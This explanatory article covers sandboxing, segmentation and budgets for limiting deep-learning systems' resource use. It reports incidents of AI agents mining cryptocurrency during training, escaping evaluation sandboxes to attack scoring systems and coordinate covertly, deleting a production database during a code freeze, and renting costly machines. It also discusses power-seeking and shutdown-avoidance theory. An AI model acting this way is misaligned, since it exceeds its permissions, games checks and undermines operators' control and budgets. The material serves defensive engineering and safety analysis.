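# Sandboxing and segmenting deep-learning systems to limit their use of resources

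## What learning systems consume and how it can be bounded

In deep learning, a computer adjusts the numbers inside a large network, called its parameters, until the network's outputs fit a set of examples or earn a high score. The resulting systems need a lot of hardware. Many also run commands, rent machines and call services that charge by use, so they can consume far more computing power, storage, network capacity or money than anyone intended. Engineers guard against this mainly with sandboxes and segmentation. A *sandbox* is an execution environment that restricts what the code inside it can read, change, reach and consume. *Segmentation* divides networks, accounts and shared services into parts so that a problem in one part does not spread to the others.

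### Where the resources go

Training adjusts a model's parameters and mainly uses time on *accelerators*, the chips (usually graphics processors, or GPUs) that do the arithmetic of deep learning. Engineers measure this time in accelerator-hours, so 64 chips running for ten hours use 640. Training also reads examples from disk, saves copies of the parameters to storage and moves large amounts of data between the chips over a network. In the simplest case, engineers can predict all of this because they fix the number of chips and steps before they start.

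Inference, the use of a trained model, also occupies accelerators, but customers usually pay per *token*, the unit of text that a language model reads and writes.

Consumption is much harder to predict when the model is part of an *agent*, a language model run in a loop in which it chooses actions, such as commands or web requests, and receives their results. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop step by step. Suppose a coding agent has to fix a failing test in a program. The runtime, an ordinary program wrapped around the model, sends the model the task and a list of tools. The model replies with a command, such as one that runs the tests. The runtime executes the command, appends the output to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the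 runtime reaches its maximum number of steps, if it has one.

Each round therefore processes everything that came before it again. If every round adds about *k* tokens, then *n* rounds send the model *k* + 2*k* + … + *nk* = *kn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens. Fifty rounds of 2,000 tokens make a conversation 100,000 tokens long, but the model has processed about 2.5 million. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight models, run as agents on 500 real programming problems, used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code. Input tokens were the main cost, even though providers can store repeated text and charge less for it.

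The agent's commands use the memory, processor and disk of an ordinary computer. They usually run in a *container*, which gives a program its own view of files, processes and network while sharing the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded 144 coding tasks in containers without resource limits. An agent's container used about 185 MB of memory at rest. When the agent ran a test suite or installed a package, new processes started and memory use could jump to 4 GB, then fall back within seconds. Average processor use stayed below 14% of a single core. The container images, which hold the software each task needs, typically took 3.5 GB of disk space each, and those for 111 of the tasks took 456 GB in total.

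In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program changes the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Each attempt, called a *rollout*, usually runs in its own sandbox. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the service that supplies these sandboxes at Amazon. In two weeks of October 2026, it created 3.1 million of them for 122 training runs, with up to 432 GPUs working at once. The sandboxes cost only an estimated 1.7–4.0% as much as the GPUs, but they strained services that other teams' jobs also needed, because every request for a sandbox passed through those services. When two runs started together, requests reached 132 in one second, compared with an average of 1.8 per second.

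### Four causes of runaway use

*Runaway resource use* is consumption that continues or grows past what the task's owner intended because nothing in the system stops it. Because the definition depends on the owner's intention, a loop that has spent twenty dollars can be runaway when a planned training run costing millions is not. An unusually high cost does not prove that a run is runaway either, since costs can vary widely between runs of the same task. Bai and colleagues found that a model's most expensive run on a problem cost on average about twice as much as its cheapest, and in extreme cases thirty times as much. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found a narrower spread, 1.34-fold, when an agent repeated an identical specification. An owner who has never specified the intended consumption as a number will have trouble telling when a run has exceeded it.

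The simplest cause is a software fault. The coding agent's test fails because a package is missing, and the agent keeps rerunning it; Zheng and colleagues saw up to 56 such repeats in a row. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) call a cycle of model or tool calls an "infinite agentic loop" if no effective stopping rule covers it. In one of their examples, the program keeps calling the model as long as the model requests web searches. Each pass makes the conversation longer, and only the model's output can end the loop. The team scanned the source code of 6,549 agent projects with an automatic tool and confirmed by hand 68 of the 74 loops it flagged. The confirmed loops were in 47 projects, under 1% of the total, though the scan could catch only faults visible in the code and left out agents that simply make no progress.

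Such faults cost people money. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed overruns from public bug reports between 2023 and 2026, the worst of which cost about $2,150. Retry loops are the largest group in the wider catalogue, with 27 of 110 entries. Because Khan searched for overruns, the catalogue shows that they recur across independent projects but not how common they are. The fault may also lie outside the agent. In a stress test at Amazon, programs stopped waiting for sandboxes that the cluster still created, and at the peak Yan and colleagues counted at least 4,181 more live sandboxes than agents to use them.

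Resource use can also grow out of control when every component works as designed, if the objective rewards using more. For example, if the coding agent's score counts passed tests but ignores the resources it uses, another attempt is always worth making.

In the third case, the system takes resources that nobody gave it. *Let It Flow* (2025), a report on training an agent model called ROME, describes an example first-hand. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged traffic from the training servers, and the engineers at first suspected a misconfiguration or an intruder. The alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several runs. The engineers compared the times with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the model was running tools and code. The model had used GPU capacity to mine cryptocurrency and had opened a connection to an outside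 address. Neither action was requested in the prompts or required by the tasks. The matching times make the model's involvement hard to doubt, but the report's explanation, that the behavior was a side effect of reinforcement learning, is an inference from the logs.

The last cause is an outsider who drives up consumption. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* describes how Jesse Davies, an Australian AI consultant, left an access key in a published project, and someone used it to send more than 60,000 requests overnight. An attacker can also drive up consumption through the owner's agent. According to Tech Times' *AI Agents Can Be Tricked Into Burning Cash* (2026), researchers raised an agent's cost per query by up to 658 times while it still completed its task, so an owner who checked only the results would have seen nothing wrong.

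Each cause has its own fix, such as correcting a loop, improving the objective or revoking a key. But the owner often learns the cause late, as the engineers in the mining case did, and the system keeps using resources in the meantime. A limit on consumption works even before anyone knows the cause.

### What a boundary can limit

A resource counter inside an agent's own program may miss a runaway loop, and an agent that can edit its own program can edit the counter. A *hard limit* is therefore a ceiling enforced by something outside the limited system, which refuses or stops further use when consumption reaches it. An *alert* is a message that consumption has passed a threshold, and it does not stop anything by itself. Even a hard limit may act late, and *overshoot* is what the system consumes between reaching a limit and stopping.

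Davies had set a budget of about $7, but it did not stop the requests. The account also had a spending cap of $1,400. The bill came to about $18,400, so if the cap was meant as a hard limit, the overshoot was about twelve times the cap. The name of a setting is a poor guide to whether it will stop usage. Docker's *Resource constraints*, the manual page of a widely used container system, distinguishes hard memory limits from "soft" ones, which let a container use as much memory as it needs until the host runs short.

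A boundary can limit how much a system uses, what it can reach, and for how long. These are separate settings, so getting one right does not correct the other two.

Suppose the coding agent from before runs in a perfectly isolated container, where it cannot read the host's files, see other programs or use a network. Its owner has not changed the memory setting, and Docker warns that a container has no resource constraints by default. The agent runs a test that loads an enormous data set. The host runs out of memory, and the kernel starts killing processes to free some. It may kill any process on the machine, including the container system itself or a neighbour's database, and killing the wrong one can bring down the whole host. Although the isolation held, the *blast radius*, everything that one failing or misbehaving system can damage or use up, was the entire machine. An operator watching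 the machine could not have stepped in quickly enough, since Zheng and colleagues saw memory use change by as much as 2.9 GB within one second. With a hard memory limit, the kernel kills processes inside the container instead, so the agent may lose its work but its neighbours keep theirs.

A container's memory limit does not apply to other machines, which an agent inside can rent if the container has an internet connection and a credential for the owner's cloud account. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) reports a similar case from May 2026. An agent with access to Amazon's cloud was assigned to scan a hobbyist network, which a server costing $5–10 a month could have done. It started five machines, each with 48 virtual processors and 192 GiB of memory. The bill for 24 hours was $6,531.30, which Amazon later reduced to $1,894. The article is a secondary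 source for a single case, but the same thing could happen whenever an agent, like this one, can spend money without a limit. Limiting what the agent could reach would have helped. An owner can withhold the credential, confine it to a separate account that cannot start large machines (segmentation), or restrict *egress*, the network traffic leaving a sandbox or segment, so that the agent cannot contact the cloud provider.

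Suppose an agent runs in a container that has a memory limit, holds no cloud credential, and can contact only the model. On Friday evening it begins rerunning a test that can never pass. It stays under its memory limit all weekend, but the token bill grows and nobody else can use the reserved memory. Most limits on a machine cap a rate or a level, such as two processors or 8 GiB, and don't bound the total used over an open-ended run. A system that can use at most *r* units an hour and must stop after *T* hours can use at most *r* × *T* units. Two processors running for one hour use two processor-hours, but left running from Friday evening to Monday morning they use more than a hundred. For tokens and money, a hard limit on the running total bounds use just as a deadline does.

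The settings also interact. Destroying the container at a deadline will not switch off machines the agent has already rented, so a time limit is only as effective as the limit on what the agent can access outside the container.

### Where the practice comes from

Most of this is operating-system security applied to learning systems. When several people began to share one computer, its operating system had to keep their programs apart. Pirch and colleagues trace today's tools back to that work: process isolation, least privilege (a program gets only the access its job needs), Linux control groups (which meter and cap what a set of processes consumes), and network filters. They compare the language model to an untrusted user and the runtime to the kernel.

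A smaller body of work proposes ways to confine advanced AI. In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy asked how to test a system of unknown ability and motives without letting it tamper with its surroundings, and proposed layering ordinary sandboxes and virtual machines. The paper lists six requirements for a container, including closed communication channels, trustworthy logs and a clean reset, but none of them limits resource use. Their follow-up, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), cites Yampolskiy's 2012 paper on the "confinement problem". *On Controllability of AI* (2020) reviews the literature and concludes that confining a powerful system is unlikely to succeed, citing a proof that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether running it will harm people. That proof does not apply to memory limits, which the kernel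 enforces by counting the memory a program uses, without predicting what the program will do. But a capable system may still find a way around its confinement. *Airlock* (2026) reports that agents have recently bypassed sandboxes and network isolation, and that the incidents led OpenAI to re-examine the security of its training platforms.

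## Why an optimiser without limits keeps using more

An optimiser is a system that picks whichever available action scores best on its objective. Whether it ever stops using more resources depends on whether the objective counts their use. A coding agent scored only on passed tests always has a reason to try again, so it can run all weekend even if its own code has no faults.

### What a price on consumption changes

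One system maximises its reward *R*. Another maximises *R* − λ*C*, where *C* is what it consumes and λ is a penalty per unit of consumption. If one more step would raise the expected reward by Δ*R* and consume Δ*C*, the system with the penalty takes the step only when Δ*R* is greater than λΔ*C*, while the system without it takes the step whenever Δ*R* is greater than zero. Extra effort usually brings less and less reward, so Δ*R* eventually drops below λΔ*C* and the system with the penalty stops. Δ*R* may never drop to zero, so the system without the penalty may keep consuming more.

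Some invented numbers make the difference concrete. There is a 0.8 probability that a task is solvable at all. If it is, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.02, whatever happened before. Success is worth $100 and an attempt costs $0.50. Each failure is weak evidence that the task is hopeless, and by Bayes' rule the probability that it is solvable after *n* failures is

*p*ₙ = 0.8 × 0.98ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.98ⁿ + 0.2)

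The next attempt is worth 0.02 × $100 × *p*ₙ on average, or $2 × *p*ₙ. That is $1.60 at the start, well above the $0.50 cost. The value falls to $0.50 when *p*ₙ reaches 0.25, after about 123 failures. A system that counts the cost stops there, having spent $61.50. It has no reason to look further ahead, because *p*ₙ falls with each failure, so no later attempt will be worth its cost either.

A system that ignores cost always has a reason to try again after a failure. After 1,000 failures it has spent $500, and the next attempt is worth about a millionth of a cent. That is still more than zero, so it tries again. The run ends only when an attempt succeeds, so it never ends on the one task in five that has no solution.

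The owner gains very little by letting the system continue after 123 failures. Stopping there solves 73.3% of tasks, compared with 80% for never stopping, which lowers the expected reward by $6.67 per task. It also keeps average spending to about $31 per task. Without the stopping rule, average spending grows for as long as the system runs, because the system keeps spending money on tasks it can't solve.

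Even an inaccurate price can make the system stop. If the objective counts $0.05 per attempt, a tenth of the true cost, the system stops after about 250 failures, roughly twice as many as it should. A wrong belief about the task can do more harm. If the system starts with a probability of 1 that the task is solvable, *p*ₙ stays at 1 however often it fails. Each attempt then keeps an expected value of $2, so the system never stops, even though its objective includes the full cost. A price also limits only the resources it is attached to, so an agent charged for tokens may still treat rented machines as free.

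A cost term in the objective is therefore not a hard limit, because it works inside the system and depends on the system's own estimates. But an owner who knows the numbers in the example can refuse the 124th attempt from outside, which makes a system that ignores cost use exactly as many resources as one that accounts for it.

### How fast consumption can grow

Attempts made one after another each use the same amount of resources, so total use grows linearly. Agents that start other agents can increase it much faster. Suppose an agent hands parts of its work to five sub-agents, each of those does the same, and this continues for four generations. There are then 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 agents, 80% of them in the last generation. A fifth generation would bring the total to 3,906. A rule that no agent may start more than five others would permit all of this, and a spending cap of $10 per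 agent would let the 781 agents spend $7,810 between them.

The other source of rapid growth is that the model rereads the whole conversation at every turn, so the total number of tokens it reads grows with roughly the square of the number of turns. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads about 10 million tokens over 100 turns and about 1 billion over 1,000 turns. The two kinds of growth multiply, so 781 agents that each run for 100 turns read nearly 8 billion tokens.

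With caching, the provider charges less for repeated text. If repeated text costs a tenth of the normal price, the 1,000-turn run costs as much as about 102 million tokens at full price. That is a large saving, but the cost still grows with the square of the number of turns, because caching doesn't reduce the number of rereads.

Shortening the history keeps total token use roughly proportional to the number of turns. Suppose the runtime replaces old turns with a summary whenever the history reaches 100,000 tokens. The model then reads at most 100,000 tokens per turn, or 100 million over 1,000 turns, plus whatever it takes to write the summaries. Long runs usually need some such measure anyway, because a model accepts only a limited amount of text at once and would otherwise have to read 2 million tokens on the 1,000th turn. Like the previous measure, shortening doesn't make the agent stop,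 and if the summary leaves out a failed attempt, the agent may repeat it.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, analysed about 1,300 very long agent transcripts. They gave most of the reading to other agents, which often managed large nested trees of sub-agents. In six days they used roughly $400,000 of model credits. The researchers wanted this analysis, and OpenAI had supplied the credits and raised the rate limits for it, but a tree of agents that nobody meant to start could cost as much.

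### The argument that almost any goal favors more resources

An older argument holds that a capable system would also acquire resources beyond those it could already reach. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced systems, even those with harmless goals, will have drives to acquire resources and use them efficiently unless their designers take care to prevent them. In the standard illustration, from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, an agent assigned to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, might turn the whole planet into computing hardware to do so.

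In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the idea in general form as the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that some intermediate aims help with so many different final goals that a broad range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Acquiring resources is an obvious candidate because, according to LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, a system can turn time, space, matter and energy into more hardware, backups and protection, which serve almost any goal.

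Greater efficiency doesn't necessarily reduce a system's total use of resources. If the objective doesn't penalise consumption, the system can use whatever it saves on one attempt for the next.

The argument assumes that the system chooses its actions by their expected effect on a goal, that more resources improve its prospects, and that getting them helps the goal more than it hurts. The second assumption is plausible for a coding agent, which could run larger tests or try several repairs at once. The third can fail if the objective charges for machines, because renting a second one to finish a $5 task may cost more than it is worth.

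Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, formalised part of the argument using a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential choice. It has a finite set of states, a reward for each state, and actions that lead from one state to another with fixed probabilities. A *policy* specifies an action for every state. An *optimal* policy collects as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1.

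Their measure of power is the agent's average ability to do well from a given state *s*, across many possible reward functions:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*\*(*s*, γ) is the most reward any policy can collect from *s* under the reward function *R*, and E averages over reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for already being in *s*, which the agent can't control. The fraction in front stops the value from growing without bound as γ approaches 1.

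Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end receives that one state's reward for ever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one random number. If it can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, it takes the better of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. With *n* such choices, its power is *n*/(*n* + 1). Each new option increases the agent's power, but by less than the one before. The second adds 1/6, and the 101st adds less than 0.0001. An agent with no penalty for adding options still gains from the 101st, but even a small penalty per option would make it stop much earlier. The stopping problem works the same way, with attempts instead of options.

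The main results concern what is optimal for "most" reward functions, where "most" is counted over the ways of rearranging rewards among outcomes. Suppose an agent must end up in one of three states: shutdown, or either of two states it can reach only by staying on. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these states. The 3 falls on shutdown in two of them and on another state in four, so avoiding shutdown is optimal in four cases out of six. If the agent could reach 100 states by staying on, the share would be 100 out of 101. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this count. If the outcomes available through one action contain a copy of those available through another, then every reward function that favors the smaller set has a rearranged counterpart that favors the larger one.

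The conditions are demanding. The environment must have finitely many states, the agent must be able to see which state it is in, and its policy must be optimal. The two sets of outcomes must also match closely enough for the rearrangement to work, and irregular randomness in the environment can prevent this. The result on shutdown follows from the theorem about where agents end up, which also assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over unlimited time.

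The theorem doesn't cover resources, which is its most important gap for resource use. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies would tend to accumulate resources when γ is close to 1, at the expense of other agents. A count of rearrangements is also not a probability, because nobody picks an objective by shuffling rewards at random. An owner who puts the 3 on shutdown gets an agent that shuts down. Similarly, somebody chose the objective *R* − λ*C*, and its optimal policy may well be to stop early, whatever is optimal for most other objectives.

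### How far the argument applies to trained systems

The strongest reason for doubt is that training produces a network that scored well on its training examples, not an optimal policy. That network may never estimate the value of another attempt. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments. In a later revision, they cautioned that their results do not prove that superintelligent systems would seek power.

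Turner's follow-up work replaces optimality with *retargetability*, which roughly means that changing some setting, such as the reward, can redirect the decision-making process from one outcome to many others. Processes that are far from optimal, including some forms of reinforcement learning, can meet this condition, and it is enough to produce similar tendencies. This addresses the objection that the earlier result applies only to perfect optimisers. The follow-up still counts possible settings, so it does not show how often developers choose the ones that lead to trouble.

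A system that is far from optimal can still use a lot of resources. Zheng and colleagues observed an agent rerunning the same failing test 56 times, when a good optimiser would have noticed the missing package after the first few failures. Bad judgment and single-minded optimisation can produce the same bill, so an owner cannot tell from the bill alone which was responsible.

Philosophers have questioned the argument even for ideally rational agents. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to study agents whose basic desires are chosen at random. He finds that rationality biases such agents towards some kinds of choice, including those that leave less to chance and those that preserve the agent's current desires. Neither bias is the same as a bias towards more processors. An agent that wants to leave less to chance might run one more test before finishing, which uses more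 resources, but it might equally avoid renting twenty unfamiliar machines because that could go wrong in many ways.

The bias towards preserving desires matters if developers plan to add a resource penalty to a running system. Omohundro expected almost all systems to protect their objectives from modification, and changing *R* to *R* − λ*C* is a modification. But *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Southan, Ward and Semler, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Developers can avoid this dispute by including the penalty before training.

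*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* challenges the claim that resources "promote" almost any goal. Something might promote a goal by making it more likely, or by fitting it in the right way. The paper argues that neither account supports the version of the argument that predicts danger. For example, a tenth machine may in principle make a coding agent slightly more likely to succeed, but still be useless if the obstacle is a missing password.

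The general argument therefore gives a reason to watch for resource-seeking in capable systems, and suggests roughly when resource-seeking would help them achieve their goals. It doesn't show how strong the tendency is in any current model. Researchers have to find that out by observing what trained agents do when their tasks go badly.

### What OpenAI's agents did with tasks they could not solve

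In August 2026, OpenAI published an unusually detailed technical report after agents under evaluation had left their sandboxes and broken into outside systems. The evaluation, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Across many attempts, no model had produced a correct answer to 198 of its 898 tasks, or 22%. This makes the one-in-five share of hopeless tasks in the stopping example plausible.

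Nobody knows exactly how many of the 198 are impossible. METR cites the benchmark's creators as estimating that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended weakness. That is more than the share left unsolved, perhaps because a model can sometimes reach the right answer by another route. Either way, further honest work was very unlikely to solve many of the tasks in the evaluation, and agents had no reliable way to know this at the start.

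The agents rarely gave up. Many discovered that they could leave messages for one another through a shared internal service, and they used it as a message board. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved. An unsolved task was more than forty times as likely to come up as a solved one, which is hard to explain by chance. Agents whose tasks were going well had little reason to look for help.

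One agent concluded that the weakness it was supposed to use could not give it the answer. A system that counted the resources used by further attempts would have stopped there, but this agent asked the others for ideas. Another agent, already taking part in the intrusion, admitted that this was outside the intended scope, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

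OpenAI gave the agents different allowances of reasoning tokens, some far larger than its products offer, and found that agents allowed to work longer were more likely to probe their sandboxes and join the board. Whether longer runs made the agents more willing to break rules or only gave them more chances to do so cannot be determined from these figures. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of finding the board on each turn. It has about a 10% chance of finding it over 100 turns and about a 63% chance over 1,000, even if its inclinations stay the same. These added chances are a good reason to limit the length of runs.

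Training may help explain why the agents looked beyond their tasks. OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks, but there are so many tasks that some inevitably have missing tools or wrong settings. When a task has no legitimate solution, only rollouts that go out of bounds can get a reward. In one such task, the agent had to set a social media post to a particular time, but the interface offered no way to do so. The agent explored its environment, found that it had much more access than anyone had intended, and used that access to change the time, for which it received a positive reward.

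OpenAI reviewed the reasoning the model had written during one of its training runs and found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing became more common as training went on. Rewards that strengthened the habit would explain the increase, but the evidence comes from a single run, with no comparison run that withheld the rewards. A model also gets better at finding openings as it becomes more capable during training. In a later experiment with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its coding product, the tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym fell to less than 1% of its earlier level, which suggests that the habit can be changed. OpenAI calls that result preliminary.

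All of this is strong evidence of persistence. To show a drive for resources, agents would have to acquire more than their tasks could use, or seek computing power whatever the task was. METR's analysis suggests that most agents had other main motives. It covered 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several motives at once. Ninety-seven wanted access to the program that scored their work or information about it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. The main motive was the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or records for about 30%. A model classified the motives and the investigators had no time to check its work closely, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain.

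The 66 agents fit a modest version of instrumental convergence, because agents with different tasks sought some of the same means. Those means were mostly ways to gain access. When agents took over a sandbox that someone else had rented from a cloud provider, they did so mainly for easier access to the internet. None of the motives in METR's table was a longer run or a larger budget.

Some agents gave up budget they already had. Groups of agents ran risky experiments on the scoring system, and an agent that volunteered could lose its chance to finish its own task. One volunteer with a very large budget left hesitated, then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It valued its budget by what the budget could still do for the score, and once its own task seemed lost, it used the budget to help the others instead of hoarding it. Another agent, in METR's paraphrase,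 took its large budget as a reason to do exploratory research that would help its peers. Neither agent valued unspent budget for its own sake, which is what the objective *R* with no penalty for resource use would imply.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* goes further, saying that models now have all three and could act in pursuit of their own goals, "like acquiring more compute". METR's summary uses "motive" for whether agents might attempt harmful actions of any kind, so its judgement does not establish that they want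 computing power. ROME's cryptocurrency mining is closer to the feared pattern of an AI system acquiring more resources, but its motive is also uncertain because it is inferred from logs.

For someone setting limits, the difference between persistence and a drive for resources matters less than it might seem. An agent that merely keeps trying will stop when something outside it blocks the next attempt, provided it cannot get around the block. The agents at OpenAI got around some of their barriers simply because their task was unfinished.

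## Setting a budget for a run and a way to stop it

To block an agent's next attempt from outside, the owner has to decide before the run starts how much the agent may use and what will stop it. *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out that nobody can know in advance what an agent run will cost. The owner can still work out the most it could cost, but this requires an inventory of everything the system can reach.

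### Taking an inventory

Each row of the inventory names a resource, the greatest rate at which the system could use it, and the person or mechanism that can stop that use. For the coding agent, with invented figures, it might look like this:

| Resource | Greatest possible rate | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Model tokens | $120 an hour (the provider allows 20 calls a minute, at up to $0.10 each) | Whoever can revoke the model key |
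| Rented machines | $200 an hour (the cloud account's quota is 100 machines, at $2 an hour each) | The account's administrator |
| Processor and memory | Everything the host has | The host's kernel, if someone has set a limit |
| Disk | 720 GB an hour, which fills a 500 GB disk in 42 minutes | A storage quota |
| Outgoing traffic | 450 GB an hour over a one-gigabit link | The firewall |

On an ordinary day this agent might spend $2 an hour on tokens and rent no machines. It could spend up to $320 an hour, mostly on rented machines the task doesn't need, and the owner can prevent that rental by taking away the agent's cloud credential. If the agent can start other agents, the owner has to multiply every rate by the number of agents, unless the limit covers the whole group, as a rate limit on a shared key does.

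The rates should be based on quotas and hardware, because a runaway system can use resources much faster than its owner has in the past. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a campaign in which outsiders used stolen credentials to mine cryptocurrency on its customers' accounts. The intruders checked each account's quotas before renting anything, and their miners were running within ten minutes of the break-in. An owner's potential loss therefore depends on the whole quota, including any part the owner never uses.

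An entry in the last column has an effect only if something enforces it. *Bounded Loops* describes an agent that deleted a production database in July 2025 during a code freeze. The agent had acknowledged the freeze, but nothing between the agent and the database enforced it. The paper also reports a similar gap in its authors' own system, where everything an operator could inspect looked correct. It suggests asking which test would fail if someone deleted the enforcement.

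The owner also has to decide who may order a stop. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that one agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. Stop orders should therefore go through a login to the host or the cloud account, not to the agent as a message. An agent's access is usually spread across several programs, including the one that runs the model and the connectors to outside services, so the responders need a way to stop each one.

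Owners can base the budget on the value of the task. In the earlier stopping example, another attempt was no longer worth its price once the system had spent $61.50. Owners rarely know the probabilities needed for that calculation, so they usually have to go by the cost of earlier runs that succeeded. If they set a limit that 95% of those runs stayed under, it will cut off about one in twenty runs that would have succeeded. A limit just above the typical cost would cut off far more, because costs vary widely between runs of the same task. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computer networks, treats a budget as the point at which an agent must stop, hand over to a person or undo its changes. The owner should choose among these before the run, because a half-finished change to a live network may do more harm than the overspending.

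### What a delay costs

Suppose a system starts to waste a resource at a steady rate *r*. Someone notices after a time *t*_detect, and the use ends a time *t*_stop after that. The loss is

*L* = *r* × (*t*_detect + *t*_stop)

The stopping time includes the time people take to decide, which can be much longer than the shutdown itself.

A training run on 64 accelerators, at an assumed $3 an hour each, costs $192 an hour. If it gets stuck on Friday at 18:00 and nobody looks at it until Monday at 09:00, those 63 hours cost $12,096. Shutting the machines down in one minute instead of thirty would save about $93, so nearly all of the loss comes from the time before anyone noticed.

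A hard limit removes detection from the calculation. If the limit is *B*, the loss is at most

*L* = *B* + overshoot

With a deadline of six hours, the same run costs $1,152. If the machines take another five minutes to shut down, that adds $16. The deadline works even when nobody is monitoring the run, but it also stops a healthy run that needs seven hours, so someone has to be able to extend it. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* describes how the security company confines its own agents. In its system, only a person can raise a limit during a run, and a request that nobody answers is denied.

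How far a run exceeds its budget depends on when the mechanism checks spending. Khan, whose catalogue of overruns appeared earlier, also ran agents against very small spending caps. Tools that added up the cost after each model call allowed one call too many. Limits on the number of calls did much worse because calls vary in price, and spending reached as much as 1,395% of the cap. A program that reserved the greatest possible cost of each call beforehand, and refused the call if the budget could not cover it, never exceeded the cap. This works only if the estimate is an upper bound, and Khan warns that it can fail for reasoning models, whose providers may bill for hidden tokens beyond the output limit.

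Agents that share a budget can overspend it even if each one checks the balance correctly before spending. If two sub-agents both read that $5 is left and both spend $5, they exceed the budget by $5. Khan reproduced this overspending in 30 out of 30 runs. With a lock that let only one sub-agent at a time read and change the balance, no runs overspent.

The steady-rate formula gives much too low a figure when consumption grows. Suppose spending starts at $10 an hour and doubles every hour, as it might if each rented machine rents another. After *T* hours the total is

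*L* = ∫₀ᵀ 10 × 2ᵗ d*t* = 10 × (2ᵀ − 1) / ln 2

The loss comes to about $3,700 after 8 hours and about $59,000 after 12. Cutting the response time from 12 hours to 6 reduces it to about $900, whereas a loss that accrued at a constant rate would only halve.

Now suppose that each machine costs $1 an hour, that ten are running at the start, and that the account allows no more than 20. Spending reaches $20 an hour after the first hour and stays there, so 12 hours cost about $234. Without the cap, responders would have to stop every machine within about four hours to keep the cost that low. Even if nobody notices for the whole 63-hour weekend, the cap limits the cost to about $1,250. A cap on the number of machines therefore matters more than a quick alert, and its advantage increases with the rate of growth. If spending doubled every ten minutes without a cap, stopping the machines after one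 hour would leave a bill of about $150, and stopping them after two hours would leave one of nearly $10,000.

### Noticing runaway use

Alerts are also useful below the limit, where a stuck run wastes money without breaking any rule. The earliest signals usually come from provisioning (the creation of machines, keys and scheduled jobs), because it happens before most of the money is spent, whereas the bill can arrive hours later. For a coding agent that should never rent anything, one new machine justifies an alert. The Amazon training service that Yan and colleagues described creates sandboxes by the million, so that threshold would be useless there. A better signal for it is the gap between the number of live sandboxes and the number of agents using them.

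Very low or very high utilisation, the share of a machine's capacity in use, can indicate a problem. A crashed training job may hold 64 accelerators at almost zero utilisation and cost as much as a working one. High utilisation is harder to interpret, because a training server that is mining cryptocurrency looks about as busy as one that is training. The firewall exposed ROME's mining by flagging network connections that training did not need.

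A traffic alert also exposed an incident at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests the abilities of advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in a security test took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July 2026. On the morning of 28 July, general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines. But the activity may have gone unnoticed for up to three days before the alert. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and is now introducing some.

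Repeated actions are the most direct sign of a loop. A rule that flags the fifth identical command with identical output would have caught the agent that kept rerunning its failing test. The rule would also flag an agent that checks every minute whether a long job has finished, so it needs an exception for waiting. CrowdStrike also uses refusals as a signal, and sends an agent that keeps hitting a limit for human review. It adds that such ceilings "bound volume, not intent", so an agent that stays below them may still be doing something its owner would not want.

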